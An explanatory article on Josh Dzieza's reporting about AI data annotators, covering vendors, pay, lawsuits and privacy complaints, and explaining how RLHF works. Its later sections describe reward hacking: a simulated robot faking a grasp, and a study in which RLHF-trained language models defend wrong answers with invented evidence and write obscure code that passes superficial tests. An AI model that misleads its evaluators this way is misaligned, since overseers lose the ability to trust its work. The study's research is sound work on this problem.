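# Josh Dzieza's "AI Is a Lot of Work" and the people who label and rate data for AI

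## The article and the industry it describes

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023) is a long magazine report by Josh Dzieza about the people who label data and rate chatbot answers so that companies can train AI systems. Dzieza was then an investigations editor at The Verge, a technology news site, which published the report on June 20 in collaboration with New York Magazine. New York printed it under the same title in its June 19 to July 2 issue. The magazine's website titled it "Inside the AI Factory", and blogs such as Pixel Envy shared it under that name.

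Dzieza spent six months on the reporting and interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared the platforms would drop them. He also talked to the chief executive of one large data vendor, former employees of another, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and academics who study this kind of work. He tried the job himself, labeling clothing in social-media photos, marking traffic cones for self-driving cars and chatting with chatbots, as he told NPR in *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans*. He told Marketplace in *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023) that he had failed at annotation "pretty completely". The platform eventually banned his account, presumably because he had disguised his location to see what workers in other countries saw, and kept his earnings of about $1.50.

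Reporting like this is good at showing how the work operates, but it is much weaker evidence of how common any practice or experience is. For instance, Dzieza met nine people, which he calls a small sample, who worked for sites he links to the vendor Surge AI. Surge's chief executive put that workforce at 100,000.

Dzieza argues that AI companies depend on a very large workforce that the public does not see, and will continue to. Annotation is ongoing work, though engineers tend to regard it as a one-time cost. AI systems fail on edge cases, meaning situations poorly represented in their training data, so every new use of AI creates more data for people to sort. He therefore thinks AI is at least as likely to break jobs into smaller and duller tasks as to abolish them.

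### What annotation is, and why models need it

Annotation means sorting, tagging, writing or judging data by hand so that a machine-learning system can learn from it. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), a Google Research study based mainly on interviews with annotators in India, defines it a little more narrowly, as giving meaning to data through labels. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a critical history of annotation, lists many names for the people who do it: annotators, labellers, raters, crowdworkers, microworkers and microtaskers. Workers on Remotasks, the platform at the center of Dzieza's article, called themselves taskers.

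Supervised learning, the method behind most image recognition, requires labels. A developer collects pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is the correct label, such as "dog". The model guesses y from x. The training program measures how far the guess is from y and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over the whole collection many times. Photographs are nearly free, but someone who knows what a dog looks like has to supply the labels. If that person consistently labels wolves as dogs, the model will learn to do the same.

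Dzieza starts his history of the industry with the usual example, ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then a professor at Princeton, suspected that image-recognition networks needed millions of labeled pictures, while researchers had been using tens of thousands. Her undergraduates would have taken decades to label that many, at a cost of millions of dollars. Li used Mechanical Turk instead, Amazon's website where people around the world did small tasks for small payments. According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 38*, an online history of the platform, the researchers had pictures that might belong to a category, and the workers checked whether they did.

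Dzieza writes that "thousands" of workers labeled ImageNet. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) gives a much larger figure of 49,000 contributors from 167 countries over two and a half years. There is little dispute that their work was important. ImageNet made possible the advances that revived the field of neural networks, and *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of twelve years of crowdsourcing research, credits paid crowd workers with a large part in both early computer vision and later language models.

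By 2023 the work had spread well beyond photographs. One of Dzieza's main characters, a Kenyan graduate he calls Joe, had labeled footage for self-driving cars, marking every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist frame by frame and from every camera angle. A clip of several seconds took him eight hours. Other annotators classified the emotions in TikTok videos, sorted credit-card transactions by type of purchase, listened to people's requests to Amazon's Alexa, or identified corn for autonomous tractors. Many rated chatbot answers. Developers use those ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model toward the answers people prefer.

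### The supply chain

AI developers buy most of this labor through data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their output. Dzieza distinguishes three forms.

Some vendors are outsourcing firms with offices that resemble call centers. Dzieza's example is CloudFactory, based in Kenya and Nepal, where Joe earned $1.20 an hour. To study this part of the industry, Wang and colleagues interviewed 25 annotators, ten managers and industry experts, and twelve AI engineers between December 2020 and July 2021. These firms take on labeling contracts in bulk. They pay fixed salaries, provide computers, and give the customer a project manager, quality checks and non-disclosure agreements. The jobs resemble ordinary employment in some respects, with pensions and insurance, but Wang and colleagues found that the average annotator's contract lasted only 12 to 18 months.

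At the other end, open crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker let anyone sign up and start on small tasks as an independent contractor. More people may work through these sites than in the offices. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on workers who use such platforms, says that companies, call centers and start-ups recruit some data workers, but that most enter the field through global microtask sites.

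Scale AI sits between annotators and the customers who need their work, which have included OpenAI and the US military. Alexandr Wang founded it in 2016, at 19, and investors valued it at $7.3 billion in 2021. It recruited annotators through a subsidiary, Remotasks. Anyone could join, but they had to pass qualification exams and training courses, and the platform then monitored their performance. In Nairobi, Remotasks ran boot camps in an office building. Joe left CloudFactory to teach there, taking in 50 recruits every two weeks, and the graduates went home to work alone. In 2023 Scale launched a second worker platform, Outlier. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, came across it because out-of-work reporters were taking jobs on it.

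Surge AI belongs in the same middle group, though it chose its workers more selectively. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 after jobs at Google, Facebook and Twitter had persuaded him that crowdsourced labels were not good enough. He told Dzieza that five strangers can settle by vote whether a photo shows a cat, but they can't combine five jokes into a majority answer. The workers Dzieza interviewed had been doing surveys or small tasks elsewhere when they received invitations from sites with generic names: Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech and Gethybrid.io. All three appeared to belong to Surge. Chen would neither confirm nor deny this, but he talked about his annotators as a single workforce. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action that plaintiffs in California have since brought directly against Surge on behalf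 of its "data annotators".

The boundaries between these forms are loose. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* uses only two categories, general microwork sites and platforms dedicated to data labeling, and puts the Indian company iMerit in the second, alongside Scale and Surge. Wang and colleagues group iMerit with CloudFactory. Dzieza's division is still useful because it reflects how much a vendor knows about its workers and invests in them, and both matter more as tasks become harder.

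Scale, the vendor that dominates Dzieza's article, has changed a great deal since 2023 and is partly leaving the trade he described. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of the company in a deal worth about $14 billion and hired Wang as its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Scale had sold data to several competing AI developers, and one of them now owned part of it. Layoffs followed in July, along with reports that large partners were pulling back. Scale has been moving toward selling finished AI applications to businesses and governments. Its current chief executive, Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over on August 10, 2026 (Scale AI, 2026). The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* predicted that the applications business would overtake the data business within 18 months.

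### How the secrecy works

Most of the annotators Dzieza interviewed did not know whom they were working for. Joe had trained hundreds of people for Remotasks and learned only from Dzieza that Scale owned it. In 2023 Scale and Remotasks kept each other's names off their websites.

The separate brand helped keep the work secret. Vendors also gave projects meaningless code names, such as Crab Generation, Whale Segment and Pillbox Bratwurst, and repeatedly warned annotators not to discuss the work with anyone, including friends and co-workers. Dzieza gives most weight to the division of labor, in which managers cut projects into pieces so small that a worker had little to reveal. A Nairobi student he calls Victor once spent 36 hours labeling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds and never found out why. Other workers uploaded pictures of themselves staring into a webcam, then grinning,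 then wearing a motorcycle helmet.

These precautions did not always hide the customer's identity. Instructions sometimes mentioned a brand, and workers looked it up. Victor's instructions for one task were nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably been helping to train ChatGPT. A Texan whom Dzieza calls Anna asked the chatbot she was rating what its purpose was, and it produced a link to the website of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Several other annotators had identified their customer in much the same way.

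The companies say they are secretive because their customers insist on confidentiality. Scale gave this reason for Remotasks's different name, Chen gave it for Surge, and Dzieza gave Marketplace the same explanation. A competitor who could read the annotation instructions would learn what a developer was building and how, and any of the thousands of low-paid workers on a project could leak them. But confidentiality justifies the code names better than it justifies hiding the parent company. A worker who knows that Scale owns Remotasks learns very little about any customer's model, but does learn which company sets the pay and how much that company is worth. One annotator, who was labeling the emotions of people ordering Domino's pizza, worked out that he was earning a couple of dollars a week while working for a 25-year-old billionaire.

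### A workforce without a count

OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic also declined to tell Dzieza how many people annotated data for their models or where those people lived. He concluded that no detailed estimate of the workforce existed and instead gave an order of magnitude that he attributed to a recent Google Research paper, "millions" with the potential to become "billions".

He does not name the paper, which makes the figure hard to check. *Whose AI Dream?*, the Google Research study that would seem the obvious source, says in its introduction only that the industry employs "thousands". When NPR asked Dzieza for the best estimate, he gave a second basis for the number. He said he had often heard "millions" and that people in the industry considered it a safe figure. The number is therefore an informed guess, which is how he presented it.

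Larger figures in circulation measure online gig work more broadly. Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study, that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. They combined website traffic, company databases and a web survey in 17 countries, and stressed that no reliable source of data on the subject existed. The sociologist Casilli (2023) explains in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the range includes freelancing as well as microtasks, so most of the work offered on a freelance marketplace would count. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* nevertheless presents almost the same range as a count of "data laborers", a misreading that inflates the annotation workforce, perhaps by a factor of a hundred.

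Figures from single companies give some support to Dzieza's order of magnitude. Besides Chen's 100,000, *Technology Ethics in Action* records that the start-up DefinedCrowd claimed 211,468 click workers while employing about eighty people directly. It also names about two dozen competitors. These claims can't be reliably added together, because some people register and never work, and many are on several platforms at once. Surge's recruits came from other sites, and one Kenyan told Dzieza that he ran multiple accounts in multiple countries. "Millions" is a plausible count of the people who have done some annotation, but nobody knows how many do it in a given week or live on it.

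### Before and after publication

Billy Perrigo had reported on these workers before Dzieza. His investigation *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer*, published by TIME in January 2023, described Kenyans whom the vendor Sama paid less than $2 an hour to help train ChatGPT to recognize toxic content. *Whose AI Dream?* lists Sama, under its earlier name Samasource, among the start-ups that had adopted an openly ethical model built on training and local expertise. TIME's story reached some of Dzieza's own subjects when someone posted it in one of Victor's WhatsApp groups, where it made people angry. By the time Dzieza's article came out, more than 150 current and former workers at outsourcing firms in Nairobi had voted to form a union, the African Content Moderators Union. Dzieza's article went beyond Perrigo's focus on one vendor and one distressing job to cover the wider market,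 including the parts that paid Americans $30 an hour for work they enjoyed.

Longreads recommended Dzieza's article the day it appeared, and Vox devoted an episode of its daily podcast to it. In *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*, published in Fortune a day after the article, Meyer (2023) argued that low pay would lower the quality of the industry's data, because people earning as little as a dollar an hour were unlikely to apply long and confusing instructions with care. Dzieza's reporting makes this plausible but does not measure it. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an item in the newsletter of the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, drew a similar lesson and urged developers to treat annotation less like gig work and more like a profession.

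In 2024 the Online Journalism Awards named the piece a finalist for excellence in technology reporting among medium-sized newsrooms. The project description on its awards page praises it for revealing "a deliberately hidden workforce of millions" but omits how rough that number was.

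## How the work is assigned, paid and controlled

### The clothing task

Dzieza signed up for Remotasks in early 2023. He entered his computer's specifications, internet speed and some contact details, then reached a "training center" full of courses with names like Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia. Every paid task had its own unpaid introductory course. He picked GFD Chunking, which turned out to mean labeling clothes in social-media photos.

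The basic instruction was to label anything a real person could wear. This included a Kylo Ren helmet and dresses on mannequins, but excluded C-3PO and a cartoon shoe with eyeballs. Dzieza felt ready for the test but got the first question wrong. It showed a magazine with photos of women in dresses, and he reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph. For this task, though, photos of real clothes counted as real clothes. Reflections counted too, so if a woman took a selfie in front of a mirror, annotators also had to label the blouse in the mirror.

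When Dzieza reached the paid work, the instructions had grown to 43 printed pages. Annotators had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armor.

Milagros Miceli, who studies data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, told Dzieza that a person learns what a shirt is from a few examples, while a model needs thousands, all categorized with perfect consistency. A shirt reflected in a mirror produces nearly the same pattern of pixels as a shirt. If some annotators label reflections and others skip them, the model is trained toward opposite answers on different photos and learns neither rule. Skipping every reflection would also be consistent, but then the model would have to learn to recognize mirrors.

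A former Scale employee said the rules start out fairly simple. Then a thousand images come back, and the engineers notice cases nobody had thought of and argue about them. Each decision adds to the manual.

Part of an annotator's skill is ignoring common sense. One told Dzieza that the job was to think like a robot. Annotators still had to guess when the manual didn't cover a case, such as whether "traffic-control directors" included the ones eating lunch on the sidewalk. A wrong guess could get them removed from the task and sent to a different one, with new rules to learn. Dzieza's own attempt at the work ended when he was banned during a crackdown on people disguising their locations.

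### What it paid

Remotasks mostly paid piece rates, meaning a fixed sum per finished task, from a few cents to several dollars. A task could take seconds or hours, so hourly figures are estimates that workers made afterwards. Dzieza gives these:

| Workers | When | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Joe at CloudFactory, Kenya | until 2019 | $1.20 |
| Remotasks, Kenya | when the platform first arrived | $5–10 |
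| Remotasks, Kenya | early 2023 | $1–3 |
| Remotasks, United States | 2023 | $10–25 |
| Sites linked to Surge, mostly United States | 2023 | $15–30 |

By 2023, Remotasks had lost most of its advantage over the Nairobi office job Joe had left for it. The evidence for this drop is the recollections of an unstated number of Kenyans. The American range is better supported because Dzieza could compare workers' accounts with job listings.

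Counting unpaid time would lower all the Remotasks figures. For example, a Kenyan tasker who spent two unpaid hours on a course and its manual, then worked four hours at $3 an hour, would earn $12 for six hours, or $2 an hour. If the project ended after one paid hour, she would earn $1 an hour. Surge's workers told Dzieza they were paid for their training, so the real pay gap between the two vendors was probably wider than the table shows.

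Scale disputed that its rates were unfair. Its spokesperson Anna Franko said that company economists looked at the project, the skills it required and the regional cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation." Former employees described a system more like Uber's surge pricing, with pay depending on how many annotators were available and how fast the customer needed the data. Both accounts can be true, because a rate set this way is competitive more or less by definition but can also be very low where many people need work and few jobs exist. Scale later gave AFP the more specific assurance that it pays at least the minimum wage of each country where it operates (Daxia Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*), which still allows $1 an hour wherever the legal minimum is lower.

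Some of the people Dzieza met were content with their pay. Anna, the Texan who chatted with DeepMind's bot, liked the work and made about $14 an hour plus bonuses, which she compared with $10 at the local Dollar General. A man Dzieza calls Lewis often earned around $30 an hour on Taskup.ai, one of the sites linked to Surge, for tasks such as tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice. He found the work "satisfying and stimulating", but he stopped after four hours at a stretch because he was afraid of making mistakes and losing the job.

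Lewis wanted more information about what happened to his work, so that he might make a career of it. Critics of the industry often merge three complaints: low pay, unpredictable work, and workers' inability to find out what is going on or contest a decision. Lewis had only the last complaint, while many Kenyan taskers had all three. Higher rates would have helped the Kenyans a good deal, but would not have made the work steadier or given anyone a way to appeal a ban.

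### Who pays for the swings in demand

Annotators complained most often that work on Remotasks was unpredictable. There could be enough work for a full-time job for long stretches, then none for days. Annotators would spend hours on instructions and training, do a dozen tasks, and then the project would end.

Victor, the Nairobi student, had noticed that projects often appeared very late at night, so he woke every three hours or so to check his queue. When he found a task, he worked for as long as he could stay awake. Once his mother asked what was wrong with his eyes, and he looked in the mirror and saw they were swollen. He and other taskers used unofficial WhatsApp groups to announce good tasks and warn each other off bad ones. Everyone there knew to avoid the traffic-control directors task. When Victor worked out a new task, he would start a video call and show the others how to do it.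 The taskers were in effect doing, without pay, some of the training and scheduling that an employer normally provides.

Demand for annotators rises and falls because of how companies develop models. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of annotation at the start and smaller amounts for later updates, and engineers want all of it quickly to meet a launch date. A developer may need thousands of annotators for months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again.

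Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, told Dzieza that workers bear the cost of these fluctuations. This is mostly true on the platforms, because they pay per task and owe nothing when there are no tasks, whereas a company with salaried staff pays them through a slow week. The best figures come from a survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

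But workers don't always bear the whole cost of fluctuating demand. If former Scale employees are right about surge pricing, annotators earned more when a customer was in a hurry. The outsourcing firms that Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan studied paid fixed salaries, so the firms absorbed the losses in slow weeks, at least until a contract ran out. Fluctuating demand also hurts small vendors. Joe later rented an office in Nairobi and looked for annotation contracts, including blueprints for a construction company and insect-damaged fruit for an agricultural project. He had weeks with nothing to do while customers collected data, followed by deadlines he could only meet by hiring short-term contractors, which passed some of the fluctuation on to them, much as the big platforms do. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was down from two full-time employees to one.

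### Work moves, and workers follow it

In late 2022 Joe's students began telling him that their queues were often empty. Then he got an email saying the Kenyan boot camps were closing. Colleagues he had met online said that tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines, which Joe attributed to operating costs. A platform whose workers use their own computers at home leaves little behind when it moves. Joe's account of where the work went is secondhand, and some work stayed in Kenya, where Victor was still getting tasks in 2023.

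To get better-paid work, some taskers pretended to be in Singapore, the Netherlands or Mississippi. They rented proxy servers, which make a computer appear to be in another country, and bought fake IDs to pass security checks. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia. Scale openly adjusts pay for the regional cost of living, so a worker with the same skills can earn much more by seeming to be elsewhere. This was a real fraud problem for Scale, because a customer who pays for Malaysian annotators may need people who know Malaysia.

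Remotasks pulled out of Kenya in March 2024. Its email to users, quoted in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024), said the company was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from March 8 and would pay for completed work, but gave no specific reasons. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month, according to the journalist Jon Gold's summary of reporting by Rest of World.

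For many Kenyans the trouble had started earlier. For *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) collected testimony from fellow former taskers. He writes that in December 2023 AirTM, the service they were paid through, announced an investigation into money from Remotasks. It later froze accounts, saying workers had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One man could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Okinyi is a labor organizer and sought out people the closure had hurt, so his interviews can't show how many lost money.

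Scale gave Rojas a different version, saying that it had reduced its operations in Kenya, closed labelers' accounts for breaking its internal rules, and paid for all completed tasks. But the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members, was considering legal action over wages it says Remotasks never paid. Rule-breaking probably explains some of the closures, since some taskers used false locations and multiple accounts, but it doesn't explain an email telling people that the company was leaving their location.

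People continued to trade in false locations after the Kenyan operation ended. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organizer, using a Kenyan phone number, claimed to hold verified accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines for Outlier, Scale's newer platform. Another member wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him to use.

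### No explanation and no appeal

Several workers in Dzieza's article couldn't tell why the platform had made decisions that helped or hurt them. Anna saw colleagues become reviewers and Slack administrators, which gave her hope of a longer career, but she did not know how the company had chosen them. One Kenyan worker lost his account, never learned why, and decided to stop following the rules.

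Rojas found the same problem elsewhere. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, works for five platforms at five to 25 cents a task. She said one of them had failed to pay her around $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. She couldn't name the company because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The secrecy that customers demand to protect their models can also protect a vendor from public complaints about wages.

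Asking for better conditions can be risky even in the United States. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a contractor that helped train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people after several complained about pay differences and called for improvements. Rojas does not establish that the complaints caused the dismissals. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' conditions.

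### How typical these accounts are

Dzieza's two dozen interviews can't show what most taskers earn or whether they like the work. People who agree to talk to a reporter, or who are active in WhatsApp groups, may well be more committed or more aggrieved than other taskers.

Later in 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers in the Philippines. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished work. This is strong evidence that payment problems extended well beyond Kenya, though again the workers who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who talked to click workers from 30 countries, told Rojas that labelers are generally 18 to 30 years old, mostly live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

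AWU-CWA and TechEquity have the most useful numbers, from their 160 survey responses and 15 longer interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance through their employer. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $11.75 an hour. Nobody has a list of American data workers to sample at random, and AWU-CWA, as a union, has an interest in the result, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. Still, $15 is close to Anna's pay and within Dzieza's range for American Remotasks workers.

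The two organizations conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. This seems right for unpaid waiting and poor training, since 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The comparison is weaker on pay, because earning $15 an hour is a different problem from earning $1 to $3 an hour, even allowing for the cost of living.

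### Lawsuits over employment status

Most platform annotators are legally independent contractors, so in the United States they generally have no guaranteed minimum wage or overtime pay. In December 2024 a former worker, Steve McKinney, sued Scale in San Francisco on behalf of a proposed class. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour on Outlier, then used algorithms to cut or deny pay when a project ran past its time limit.

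California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things: that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. Scale's usual business was producing labeled data, which made the second point hard to prove. The parties settled for $12.5 million, according to the employment-law firm King & Siegel (*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*), and the court gave preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale, directly or through two other companies, while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, so the taskers in Nairobi get nothing. Scale denied liability, and because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether its annotators were employees.

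Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers, alleges that Scale demanded unpaid training, tracked every keystroke and made people view gruesome material that traumatized many of them. The training allegation is consistent with Dzieza's experience of the clothing task. Scale told Rojas that it always warns workers before they see disturbing material, lets them break off a task and offers mental-health support. Gazetteer SF reported that a former employee, Chloe Agape, filed another wage suit in May 2025, on the same day that the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company. The claims in the proposed misclassification class action against Surge in California are also still allegations.

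### The European privacy complaints

On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over Outlier under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law (noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb objects to outside companies tracking people while they work, and to what it calls invasive biometric verification. Four workers also say they asked for their personal data and got no answer.

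EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026, with connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that the analytics service Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters counted as many as 19 trackers in the filings it reviewed.

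Scale told Reuters on October 28 that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Because people buy and sell Outlier accounts, preventing fraud is a credible reason for identity checks, but a much weaker one for sending data to advertising companies.

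Scale's March 2026 privacy policy for Outlier describes sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about how much data Scale collects from people at work and whether it has a lawful basis.

A separate notice from August 2026 covers the tool that records workers' screens about once a minute on some projects. Scale's legal ground for this recording is "legitimate interests" rather than consent, so its needs have to outweigh the workers' rights. Workers may refuse the recording, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects. Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment based on automated detections, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

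No regulator has yet ruled on the complaints. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, asks whether regulators in four countries will fine Scale, given that it has no base in the EU.

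## What raters teach a chatbot, and what they do not

Anna, the Texan who enjoyed her work, was one of 1,500 people in a Slack room training DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, under the code name Dolphin. She talked to it all day and kept a notebook of topics for when she ran out of ideas. Each time she typed something, Sparrow gave two responses, and she picked the better one and explained why. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and check that the bot wasn't giving medical or financial advice or pretending to be human. Often both responses were bad, but she still had to choose one. She was sometimes encouraged to write a better response herself, which she did about half the time.

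Her choices were human-feedback data, records of which answers people preferred. People in the industry told Dzieza that a basic preference like hers sold for about $1. He argues that training on such data makes a chatbot produce answers that raters approve of, which may not be accurate.

### From a choice to a trained model

OpenAI published the standard method in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000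 prompts, which gave between six and 36 paired comparisons per prompt.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r. The score is meant to predict people's choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

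In the last step people drop out. The chatbot answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to maximize the average of

r(answer) − β × ln(p_tuned(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_tuned is the probability that the chatbot now gives to an answer, and p_start is the probability before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Without a penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text so that the model would not get worse at other tasks.

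DeepMind added a second reward model, for rules, when it trained its chatbot Sparrow, as described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow's 23 rules included not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Raters tried to trick it into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The second model learned to predict those verdicts, and training combined its score with the preference score. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8 percent of such attempts.

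This process can strongly magnify a preference. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60 percent of the time. The reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximizes the formula exactly multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer over the right one by e^(gap/β). If both answers started out equally likely and β is 0.1, the multiplier is e^(4.05), so the chatbot favors the wrong answer by about 58 to 1. With β at 1, it would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split.

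Real training falls short of this ideal, and a reward model learns from patterns across thousands of comparisons rather than from one pair. The same arithmetic applies when most raters are right. If 60 percent of them prefer the right answer, the chatbot favors it by 58 to 1, which is why imperfect raters can still teach a model a great deal.

The kind of mistakes raters make also matters. If raters who would pick the right answer 90 percent of the time click at random on a fifth of their tasks, they pick it 82 percent of the time. The reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the right answer still scores higher. Random carelessness mostly weakens the training signal, while a shortcut that many raters share, such as trusting confident prose, can make the wrong answer score higher.

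### Testing the claim about approval

Dzieza's most vivid example is a simulated robot hand. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of someone's time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the project's paper, puts 5,000 choices at roughly five hours of labor, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

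OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The raters couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue. The example supports Dzieza, but here the raters only lacked information, which the researchers could supply.

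With language, it is harder to know what information is missing. The most direct test is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared each of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired people to judge whether the outputs were correct, without telling them which version had produced each one. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

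They trained the question-answering model twice, once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and once on people's verdicts about this kind of question. Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved of the outputs more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
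|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. The judges used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier.

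The researchers also ran the same training with actual correctness as the reward. This time the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Both models in the study had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead of using human ratings, because a pilot study had found that people check code in roughly this way. The study shows that a standard training process can produce misleading answers, but not how often commercial chatbots give them.

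RLHF can also make models more accurate. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stick to the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from the written demonstrations. But raters can also check answers to these tasks against the text, so the answers they approve are mostly the accurate ones. The evidence best supports a slightly narrower version of Dzieza's claim, that RLHF teaches accuracy to the extent that raters can recognize it.

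Dzieza goes too far when he writes that a model trained this way isn't learning to check its answers against external sources. Sparrow, the bot Anna was rating, learned to search Google and show a quotation next to its answer. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. Those judgments were still a form of approval, and Glaese and colleagues warn that a supported answer can be false. Some of these researchers used outside sources to check 100 conversations whose questions hadn't been chosen to trick Sparrow, and rated around 80 percent of its answers true or mostly true.

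### The 60 percent figure

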